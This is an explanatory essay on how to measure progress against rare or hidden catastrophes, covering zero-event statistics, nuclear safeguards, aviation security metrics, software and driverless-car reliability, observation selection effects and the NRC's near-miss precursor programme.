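# Measuring progress against rare catastrophes whose outcomes are hard to observe

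## Why counting outcomes fails for rare and hidden events

Governments, companies and international bodies spend large sums to prevent events that have seldom or never happened, such as nuclear war, reactor meltdowns, engineered pandemics, secret weapons programmes and loss of human control over artificial intelligence. Measuring progress means finding out whether this work has made such events less likely or less harmful. This is fairly simple for common harms. A transport ministry can track road safety by comparing deaths per kilometre driven from year to year. This is an outcome measure, which records the harm itself rather than something believed to lead to it.

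Rare events leave few or no cases on record, so the count is at or near zero in both safe and dangerous years. The count can also be zero while a hidden event is causing harm. People who work on these dangers therefore rely instead on indicators, which are observable quantities they believe change with the risk. Examples include security budgets, false alarms at missile-warning centres, the share of dummy bombs that airport screeners find, and experts' probability estimates.

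### What progress would mean

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, breaks risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. The period is easy to forget, but a one per cent chance per year is roughly a hundred times as high as a one per cent chance per century.

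Progress is a reduction in a catastrophe's probability or consequences that would not have happened anyway. Most of the difficulty is in showing that it would not have happened anyway. If a terrorist group falls apart because its leaders quarrel, the danger to airliners drops, but airport screeners have contributed nothing to the drop. Crediting the screeners with a reduction requires estimating how large the danger would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

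The probability and severity of a catastrophe can also move in opposite directions. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives nuclear disarmament as an example. Nuclear weapons could make a major war more severe but less likely, so disarmament could reverse both effects. Counting dismantled warheads would measure the reduction in severity but not the change in probability. Work against one catastrophe can also increase the risk of another. Baum points out that nuclear power can reduce global warming but also help more states develop nuclear weapons.

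### Why a zero is hard to read

A large nuclear war has never happened. The National Academies committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating its probability, and that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about a conflict with modern weapons. The exposure, or opportunity for such a war to happen, is about eighty years in one world with nuclear arsenals. Even if each year counts as a separate trial, that is fewer trials than an airline gets from its flights in a day, and so short a record without a failure supports only weak conclusions.

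Baum adds a complication called the observation selection effect. If a global catastrophe had occurred, there might be nobody alive to note it, so anyone who examines the record will tend to find no such catastrophe, whether the risk was low or humanity was lucky. The effect is strongest for catastrophes that would leave no observers. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left many people to record it, so the absence of such a war is real, though weak, evidence that the risk was low.

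Analysts who still need a probability study precursors, which are events such as the Cuban missile crisis where some but not all of the conditions for a catastrophe occurred. They also use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often to expect accidents from the failure rates of parts and how those failures combine.

Secret diversion of nuclear material poses a different problem, because it may already have happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and other measures, known as safeguards, to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. For a state whose whole peaceful nuclear programme is under safeguards, the IAEA's glossary defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find material missing need not prove that it was meant for a bomb. But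 a state that diverts material has every reason to hide the loss, so a year with no discovered diversion may mean either that none took place or that it was well concealed.

The IAEA states in its glossary that it can offer "credible assurances" but not absolute ones. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU again put the number of states with the broader conclusion at 75, with 63 more still under evaluation. Inspectors cannot yet rule out undeclared material in these other states, though no one has accused them of anything.

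Even when everyone agrees that nothing happened, there can be several explanations. The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on selected flights, at a cost of about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. Its officials cited the absence of hijackings of US carriers since 2002 as evidence that the marshals deter attackers. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, records this argument and notes that the officials had no specific evidence of the marshals' contribution. Airliners also had hardened cockpit doors, and passengers were screened. Any of these defences might have deterred a hijacker, or nobody may have planned a hijacking. The public record would look much the same in either case.

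Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the marshals' parent agency, had one better piece of evidence. In 2014 an online al-Qaeda magazine advised would-be attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. Unlike the hijacking record, this advice links a particular defence to a particular reaction, but attackers who followed it could simply have chosen another airport. From 2018 to 2021 TSA analysts studied this kind of displacement by examining how adversaries change their plans in response to the defences they perceive, and GAO closed its recommendation on measuring deterrence, marking it as implemented. Despite this research, an inspector general found in July 2024 that TSA still had no baseline goals for measuring the effectiveness of the marshals' day-to-day operations, as Government Executive reported in *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals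 to the border negatively impacts air security* (2024).

### From money spent to harm avoided

Prevention begins with activity, such as budgeting, staffing, rule-making and training. This activity is meant to change the state of hazards and defences, which includes how much dangerous material or hostile capability exists and how well locks, detectors and response teams work. That state in turn affects outcomes. An observer sees different things at each of these three stages, and needs an assumption to infer one stage from another.

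Activity is the easiest to see, but treating it as a measure of safety assumes that the activity works. TSA had between $7.0 billion and $7.7 billion a year for aviation security in fiscal years 2012 to 2016. In 2015 its prescreening programme checked every passenger record, more than 816 million in all, against watch lists. The air marshals' only performance measure was an index of how far they met their targets for covering flights and using resources, and GAO noted that this does not measure effectiveness.

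The prevention of natural disasters relies on the same assumption. Donors cite savings of seven dollars, or nearly fourteen, for every dollar they spend on preparedness. Jamieson (2016), in *Disastrous Measures*, calls such figures guesswork because researchers have seldom ruled out other explanations for the successes they describe. His own survey of Californians shows how the assumption can fail. Most respondents knew of measures they could take against a disaster but had not made a plan and carried it out. An information campaign that counted informed households would have reported this as a success.

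Observing the state of hazards and defences takes more effort. Testers can carry fake weapons through a checkpoint, engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, and inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a store. But they see only a sample, and outsiders may not see the results at all. GAO, for example, had to leave TSA's covert test results out of its public report. Some failures are not measured at all. TSA completed 816 million prescreening checks but had no way to tell how often they missed a passenger who was on a watch list.

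Predicting the outcome from the state of the defences requires assuming that the real event will resemble the test. Intelligent opponents make that doubtful. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the National Academies' nuclear study, notes that reducing a country's vulnerabilities can change what its adversaries do. Accidents involve no adversary, but people still react to protection. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research, describes how added safety features can make a system more complex, create new ways for it to fail, make workers complacent, or embolden managers to run at a faster pace.

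Everyone can see a hijacking, but a lack of hijackings is evidence of successful prevention only if one assumes that the hazard was present and the defences stopped it. Jamieson imagines an experiment that would remove the need for this assumption, in which every community suffers the same disaster at the same strength every year and researchers compare deaths and damage. Because real disasters strike haphazardly, he concludes that measuring prevention by its intended results is nearly impossible.

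In most fields, the best place to look for indicators is therefore the middle of the chain from budgets to harm. A test of defences is closer to the harm than a budget is, and its results vary even in years without a catastrophe. According to GAO, US budget guidance also recommends that deterrence and prevention programmes use proxy measures closely tied to the outcome.

### Two tests of an indicator

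How useful an indicator is depends on whether it changes when the risk changes, and whether the party being judged could change it without changing the risk.

TSA cannot fake a year without hijackings, but the count could have stayed at zero at many different levels of risk, so it is a poor measure of that risk. A count of discovered nuclear diversions is also a poor measure of risk, and it can be faked, because the state under inspection can keep it at zero by hiding what it does.

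TSA's behaviour-detection programme shows that an indicator can look scientific without having any known connection to the risk. The agency trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and cited 178 sources to support its revised list of signs. GAO found that 175 of them offered no valid evidence for the specific signs TSA cited them for, so an officer could record every sign accurately and still learn nothing about who was dangerous.

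Covert tests of checkpoints do better on the first question, because screeners who miss more dummy weapons would probably miss more real ones, but they are weak on the second. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat at 40 airports the tests that local TSA staff normally ran. Screeners performed worse for the contractor, so TSA's reported pass rates had probably been too high. The local tests were a self-assessment, in which an organisation judges its own risk or compliance. In external verification, another party checks that judgement, with its own access to evidence and its own right to report. A contractor paid by TSA has the access, but TSA decides whether to publish the results.

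Self-assessment is even less reliable when the scale is vague. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a disaster-prevention agreement adopted by 168 states, governments graded themselves from one to five on each indicator. Jamieson observes that a government that has received aid for disaster prevention and wants more has a reason to report improvement. Even an honest official may raise a score from three to four only because they read the scale differently. Jamieson would instead ask three yes-or-no questions about whether a community, household or government knows what it can do, has made a plan, and has carried it out. The answers are harder to inflate, particularly if outside experts check them. They are still a proxy, though, and he concedes that well-prepared countries have suffered badly in disasters.

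An indicator can also pass both tests at first and fail them later because people have begun to act on it. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 in an article on monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity may be genuine but depend on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

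Suppose that chemical plants whose workers report few minor faults have fewer explosions. A regulator notices this and starts to reward plants for low fault counts. Managers can now lower their counts by repairing more faults or by making it awkward to report them. Discouraging reports is cheaper, and as more managers do it, the counts fall while the danger stays the same, or grows because faults go unrepaired.

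When harms are common, people eventually notice this kind of drift. If a road authority improves its safety scores but not its roads, people keep dying, and someone compares the deaths with the scores. With a rare catastrophe, the drift may go unnoticed for decades, until the catastrophe happens. Goodhart's law is therefore a more serious problem here than in most of public administration.

### Missed violations and false alarms

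When the danger is a hidden violation, the indicator is usually the result of a check, and two probabilities describe how good the check is. Detection probability is the chance that the check finds a violation of a stated size if there is one. The size must be stated because a check that would surely detect the loss of a truckload may fail to detect the loss of a spoonful. False alarm probability is the chance that the check signals a violation when there is none.

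Neither the detection probability nor the false alarm probability means much alone. An alarm that rings constantly has a perfect detection probability but is useless. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, one of which conceals a violation, and their check has a detection probability of 90 per cent and a false alarm probability of 5 per cent. They will probably catch the violator, but they will also get alarms at about 50 innocent sites, so any single alarm is far more likely to be false than true. Making the check less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but raise the chance of missing the real violation.

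A clean result needs the same scrutiny as an alarm. If the probability of detecting a violation is 90 per cent, a clean result is substantial evidence of innocence, but if it is 10 per cent, a guilty site would pass nine times out of ten, so a clean result is very weak evidence. The National Academies committee therefore asks analysts to account for both false alarms and missed warnings whenever they revise a probability in light of new information.

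Detection probability can also serve as a partial proxy for deterrence, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the governments that considered building a secret bomb and decided against it. The IAEA glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but says it should be stronger the better the agency is at detection. Inspectors can estimate their chance of detecting a diversion of a given size, provided that the material was somewhere they were allowed to look.

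## What a record without failures can show

A short calculation shows how strong the evidence from a run of years without a catastrophe is, provided that a catastrophe is equally likely at any time and that a period without one does not change the chance of one later.

### The rule of three

Let λ be the average number of events per year and T the exposure in years. If we divide T into n short slices, the chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of no event in all n slices is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. This is the probability of zero events under the Poisson distribution. At a rate of one event per 100 years, the chance of seeing no events is about 90 per cent over a decade and about 37 per cent over a century.

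The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate after a record with no events. The convention is to reject any rate that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no events. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the bound is reached when λT equals 3, so λ is at most 3/T. For eighty years without a nuclear war, the bound is 3/80, or just under 4 per cent a year. The record alone therefore cannot rule out an average of one such war every 27 years.

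The 95 per cent bound means that a rate above it would have produced a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound. Working out that chance also requires a view of how plausible each rate was before the record began.

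Measuring progress is harder than bounding a rate. Suppose a catastrophe used to happen once in 100 years on average, and a government hopes its safety programme has reduced that rate. Rejecting the old rate at the 5 per cent level takes 300 years without a catastrophe. If the programme has halved the rate, the chance of such a record is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. The other 78 per cent of the time, at least one catastrophe happens and the programme fails the test even though it worked. Even a programme that cut the rate tenfold would fail about a quarter of the time.

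Funders have to review budgets long before 300 years have passed. A decade without a catastrophe is 95 per cent likely if the programme halved the rate and 90 per cent likely if it did nothing. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should end such a decade 51 per cent confident that the programme worked. A catastrophe during the decade would be more informative, and should leave them about 34 per cent confident. The shortage of events also makes it hard to score anyone who forecasts such catastrophes.

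Observing many similar systems at once adds exposure faster than observing one. Three hundred reactors provide 300 reactor-years of evidence in one year, as long as they are similar and do not fail together. This is why safety statistics work well for common machines.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some reliability targets are too strict to confirm from a failure-free record, even with many copies of a machine. In 1993, US aviation guidance asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10^-9 per hour) from critical equipment on civil airliners. This target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life for each critical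 system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

They asked what a tester could conclude from running a program for t0 hours without a failure. Someone close to ignorance might begin by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. A program with rate λ survives the test with probability e^(−λt0), so after the test each rate keeps a weight in proportion to that, and high rates lose most of theirs. Scaled so that the weights add up to one, the weight on λ is t0·e^(−λt0). The chance of surviving a further t hours at that rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this chance over all the rates, with their weights, gives

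t0 / (t0 + t).

If a program has run for t0 hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours without failing is one half when t equals t0. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing. Running day and night, that would take about 114,000 years on one computer or 114 years on a thousand.

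Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they also worked out what an engineer would have to believe before testing to accept, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million. In the most lenient of their examples, the engineer must already put that chance at about 46 per cent, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

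The obvious source of strong prior beliefs is the history of the design method, but that history is itself a short record without failures. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next one will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the eleventh system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

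Repairs weaken the record further. Testing tends to find the faults that often cause errors and miss those that rarely do. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would show that it had not.

Aviation certifiers at the time set no numerical target for software errors and required good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that certifiers were demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting a method that could not establish it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA shared this concern in their paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

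Some engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic, that certifiers were right not to ask for a number testers cannot demonstrate. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that a calculation that exposes weak grounds for confidence is useful, because the people who accept the risk ought to know. They add that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But more simulated hours cannot establish whether the simulator is realistic or whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

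A designer can also avoid needing such reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection than that, the extra protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Cars are an easier case, because human drivers cause deaths often enough that a driverless fleet could cover the distance needed for a comparison. In 2013 the US rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. To show that it is ten times safer, it would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

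The figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They found that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the claim they wanted to support. That would have taken the fleets of the day tens or even hundreds of years. Google had offered Congress 1.4 million miles of road testing as evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, measured in deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

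Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, is close to the RAND distance. Its city-by-city figures total 271 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) had put the total at 220 million three months earlier. At that rate, the fleet covers the RAND distance about every sixteen months.

Waymo may not be close to passing the RAND test. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, and the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. Waymo's headline comparison groups deaths with serious injuries and counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault.

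For that combined group, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Luck could have kept the number low, but a Poisson calculation puts the 95 per cent upper bound at just under eight. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is therefore very probably at least 85 per cent. Waymo also reports an 82 per cent reduction in crashes with any injury, based on far more crashes.

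The comparison has limits that more miles of the same kind would not remove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about safety on rural highways, and the national death rate is not quite the right standard for the fleet. Waymo also makes the comparison itself. However, it reports its crashes to federal authorities, and some of the research, including a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed. The software has also changed over the 271 million miles, so the record combines the results of different versions.

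Waymo can now claim a large reduction in serious crashes on the kind of streets where it operates. It cannot yet claim much about deaths alone unless serious injuries are a reliable guide to them, and near misses raise the same question in every field. It also has not refuted Kalra and Paddock, because most of these miles came after Waymo opened its taxi service in December 2018, so the public was exposed to the risk while the company measured it. A city can accept this for cars because a single crash harms few people, but nobody could license a dangerous pathogen on the same terms.

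### Putting prior evidence to work

Most developers know something about a system before they test it as a whole, because they have inspected the design, run simulations and tested the parts. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with a test record, but it requires a complete prior, which is a statement of how plausible every possible failure rate was beforehand. An engineer may be able to defend being 90 per cent confident that the goal has been met, but have no idea how to spread the remaining 10 per cent over the worse rates. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on how the engineer chooses to spread that 10 per cent.

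Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever complete prior consistent with them gives the least confidence after the test. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the RAND question. In their example, a developer aims to build a car a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90 per cent confident of having done so before the car goes on the road.

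In the worst case for a test without failures, there is a 90 per cent probability that the car only just meets the goal, with a death rate ε, and a 10 per cent probability that it is just worse than a human driver, with a death rate p. The 10 per cent goes to that car because it has the best chance of any unsafe car of passing the test. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are the starting odds multiplied by e^(n(p − ε)). The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. A developer who starts only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million miles.

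The shorter test relies mostly on confidence established before it begins. The 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90 per cent to 95, so anyone who doubts the initial 90 has little reason to accept the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. If the prior evidence supports a goal of a hundred times safer, no number of miles without failure will support a claim of two hundred times safer.

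In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that acts only when called upon, such as a reactor's protection system. They ask how many demands it must handle without failure to justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. If the prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor specifies only how much of that prior's probability falls in each of three ranges, and assumes the worst case for the rest, the answer rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. The worst-case prior for this question may not be the worst case for another, so an assessor cannot rely on one pessimistic prior for every claim.

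The worst-case search also covers only the priors. It assumes that the old record still applies, that the log contains the relevant facts, and that each trial is independent of the last. Recent work has tested all three assumptions.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a car's safe driving in autumn and winter shows about its safety in spring and summer. In its example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because bad conditions make up 9 per cent of summer driving situations and 14 per cent of winter ones. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84 per cent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this confidence to 90 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer ones would.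 Further winter driving raises it less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

The software never changes in that calculation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, had already treated a new version of a car similarly, counting the old record to the extent that the assessor trusts the new version to be no worse. Weather statistics can support such trust for a change of season, but comparable evidence is harder to find for a retrained program. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers had no measure of how similar two programs are.

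Missing detail in the log does no harm until something fails. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a car's planned manoeuvre should go ahead. It can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. While the record shows no failures, an assessor who can tell these two kinds of failure apart needs no more evidence than one who can't. In one example, after a single failure, the assessor with the detailed log needs about a thousand times as many further successes as the other assessor to regain the same confidence. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes would be enough. An assessor who sees only "one failure" in the log may therefore believe that the analysis is cautious when it is far too optimistic.

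Their result on independence matters more for rare catastrophes. If trials influence one another, dangerous conditions may cluster, with long benign stretches between them. Salako and Muhammad allow the assessor some doubt about independence and again take the worst case. Confidence first rises as clean trials accumulate, then falls, eventually towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like one benign stretch, which could occur even if the monitor's overall failure rate were high. Although this is a worst case rather than a best guess, eighty years without a nuclear war may also be closer to one long favourable period than to eighty separate trials.

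### When a failure would leave nobody to count it

All of these calculations leave out the observation selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2010) calculates how far this effect can distort estimates of how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions occur. Scientists base these estimates on traces of past events.

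Suppose 100 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge impact during some period, and a planet that is hit has only a 10 per cent chance of having intelligent life afterwards. On average, 50 planets escape and have observers, while 50 are hit and only five of those have observers. So observers exist on 55 planets, and only those on five of them, or 9 per cent, will find evidence of an impact in the rocks. Observers who took that share as the risk would underestimate it more than fivefold. For an event that nobody survives, the share would be zero however likely the event was.

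Survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, humanity was more likely to last until now if the risk was low than if it was high. Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) and denies that the unobservable histories bias estimates of catastrophic risk as survivorship bias does.

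The disagreement is about what people should take for granted when they reason from their own existence. If they treat their existence as something that might not have happened, a clean record is evidence against high extinction rates, with the strength given by the Poisson formula. If they take it as given and ask only what an observer would see, the absence of a past extinction is no evidence about the rate, because every observer would see the same thing. Philosophers have not settled which approach is right. In some cases, people can avoid the question by using other evidence. For example, the Moon's craters record past impacts, most of which had no effect on whether anyone survived.

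Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's own record despite this difficulty in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would last that long less than once in a million tries if its chance of natural extinction were one in 14,000 per year, and about one time in ten if the chance were one in 87,000. They conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year and likely below one in 87,000. The rule of three, at its usual 5 per cent level, gives a bound of about one in 67,000.

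They judged that observer selection was unlikely to invalidate these bounds. If extinction rates were high, most people who ever considered the question would live early in their species' history and have only a short record of survival. A long record would therefore be surprising if the rate were high, even though only a species that has survived can have observers. This argument would fail if a species needed about 200,000 years to produce anyone able to ask the question. The bounds are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the known frequency of large impacts and eruptions.

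The bound on the risk of natural extinction does not apply to dangers that people have created. It is tight because humans have survived natural dangers for 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years.

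## Near misses and tests of defences

A catastrophe usually requires several failures at once, and some of those failures happen far more often than the full combination. A reactor core, for example, melts only if something disrupts normal operation and its cooling systems then fail too. Plants occasionally lose outside power, but their emergency generators nearly always start. Each such outage is a precursor, which lets engineers observe part of the sequence that leads to a meltdown without a meltdown occurring.

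The frequency of a catastrophe by any one route is the frequency of its precursor multiplied by the chance that the precursor leads to the catastrophe. If a fleet of reactors loses outside power five times a year, and each loss has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a meltdown, this route leads to a meltdown about once in 20,000 years. A few years of counting can establish how often the reactors lose power, but estimating the chance that a loss ends in a meltdown still requires a model.

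### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

In 1978 a review committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors more closely. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and has since scored events as far back as 1969. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure.

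Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, compares the reports with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, a failed safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. Reviewers can also flag other events that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This review screens out about 85 per cent of the reports. NRC analysts then eliminate some of the rest with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.

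For each remaining event, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant to match what happened. The model estimates the chance of core damage from the failure rates of the plant's parts. If the reactor shut down or lost power, the analyst calculates the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but not needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. For example, a broken generator might raise a plant's core-damage frequency from one in 100,000 per year to one in 10,000 per year. Over three months, the fault would add (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 0.25, or about two in 100,000, to the chance of core damage.

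Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If one generator was out of order for 15 days and a second was under maintenance for seven of them, analysts calculate the risk separately for the eight days when one generator was unavailable and the seven when both were, then add the results. The NRC's inspection programme usually rates each of an operator's mistakes by itself, so it can miss the danger of such a combination.

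An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For shutdowns and power losses, NRC uses a higher threshold at plants where a standard loss of cooling would score more than one in a million. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored six in a million but did not count, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas that July did count, with a score of four in a million.

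### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio began a refuelling shutdown that included an inspection of the nozzles in the lid of its reactor vessel, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. On 5 March workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches in the lid. It ran through more than six inches of carbon steel to a thin stainless-steel liner, which had held back the reactor's coolant although it was not designed to. Workers came upon the cavity by chance while repairing cracks in a nozzle, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons from the case.

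NRC's analysts assessed other faults as well as the cavity. If the lid had burst, pumps would have had to recirculate spilled coolant from a sump, but debris might have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might also have failed. Together, these faults had raised the chance of core damage by about six in 1,000, according to an NRC memorandum summarising the preliminary analysis. That is equivalent to one expected meltdown among about 170 plants in the same condition. Davis-Besse is the most recent event on NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors.

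The damage took years to develop, but it added nothing to the precursor count until March 2002, because the count includes only near misses that somebody has found and understood. In 1999 staff cleaned the air coolers in the containment building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later said that staff had recognised the various problems but "no collective significance was recognised".

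Davis-Besse had also had a near miss much earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the signs and part of the core melted. The NRC later gave the 1977 event a score of one in 1,000.

### What the precursor trend shows

NRC's list has 40 significant precursors for the 1970s, 12 for the 1980s, three for the 1990s and one since then. Adding up their scores gives a rough estimate of how many meltdowns they should have produced. For the 1970s the sum is almost exactly one, and there was one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, which NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged. For the period since 1980 the sum is about 0.06.

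The close match for the 1970s is partly luck. A fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978 account for 0.7 of the total. NRC warns that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk from some events, and that its early screening rules probably left out too many others. Even so, errors in the scores would have to be very large to explain the whole decline. The absence of another US meltdown also suggests that the risk fell. At the 1970s rate of about one a decade, the chance of none in the more than four decades since 1980 would have been about 1 per cent. But that rate is based on a single meltdown, whereas the precursor list shows a decline across dozens of events.

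The last decade is harder to interpret. NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, but found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate within the decade. In 2024, analysts examined 24 of 165 event reports, and NRC identified ten precursors, including one from an inspection where the operator had filed no report. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) extends the series by a year.

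NRC takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that its oversight remains effective, but 74 events are too few to rule out a substantial rise. If 29 had occurred in the first five years and 45 in the second, the count would have risen by more than half, yet a simple comparison of the two periods would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level. NRC did find a significant decline among boiling-water reactors, but that was one of nine groups it tested. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one significant result by luck would be more than one in three.

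Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Because most of the precursors are minor faults, a drop in their number doesn't show that the risk itself is falling, and there is little other evidence beyond those two events in ten years.

### When small accidents do not predict large ones

The NRC can learn from minor faults because it models how each one could lead to a meltdown. Many industries only count them. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would also reduce deaths.

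Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of Heinrich's main critics, could not find the records behind the ratio, so nobody can check how Heinrich classified the accidents. Heinrich's ratio also described groups of similar accidents involving the same person, but later users applied it to whole factories, where small and large accidents often have different causes.

For example, a plant might have 290 slips a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and ten gas leaks, each with a one in 100 chance. If new handrails halve the slips, the plant's accident count falls by 48 per cent, but its expected deaths fall by only 11 per cent, because most of the danger comes from the leaks.

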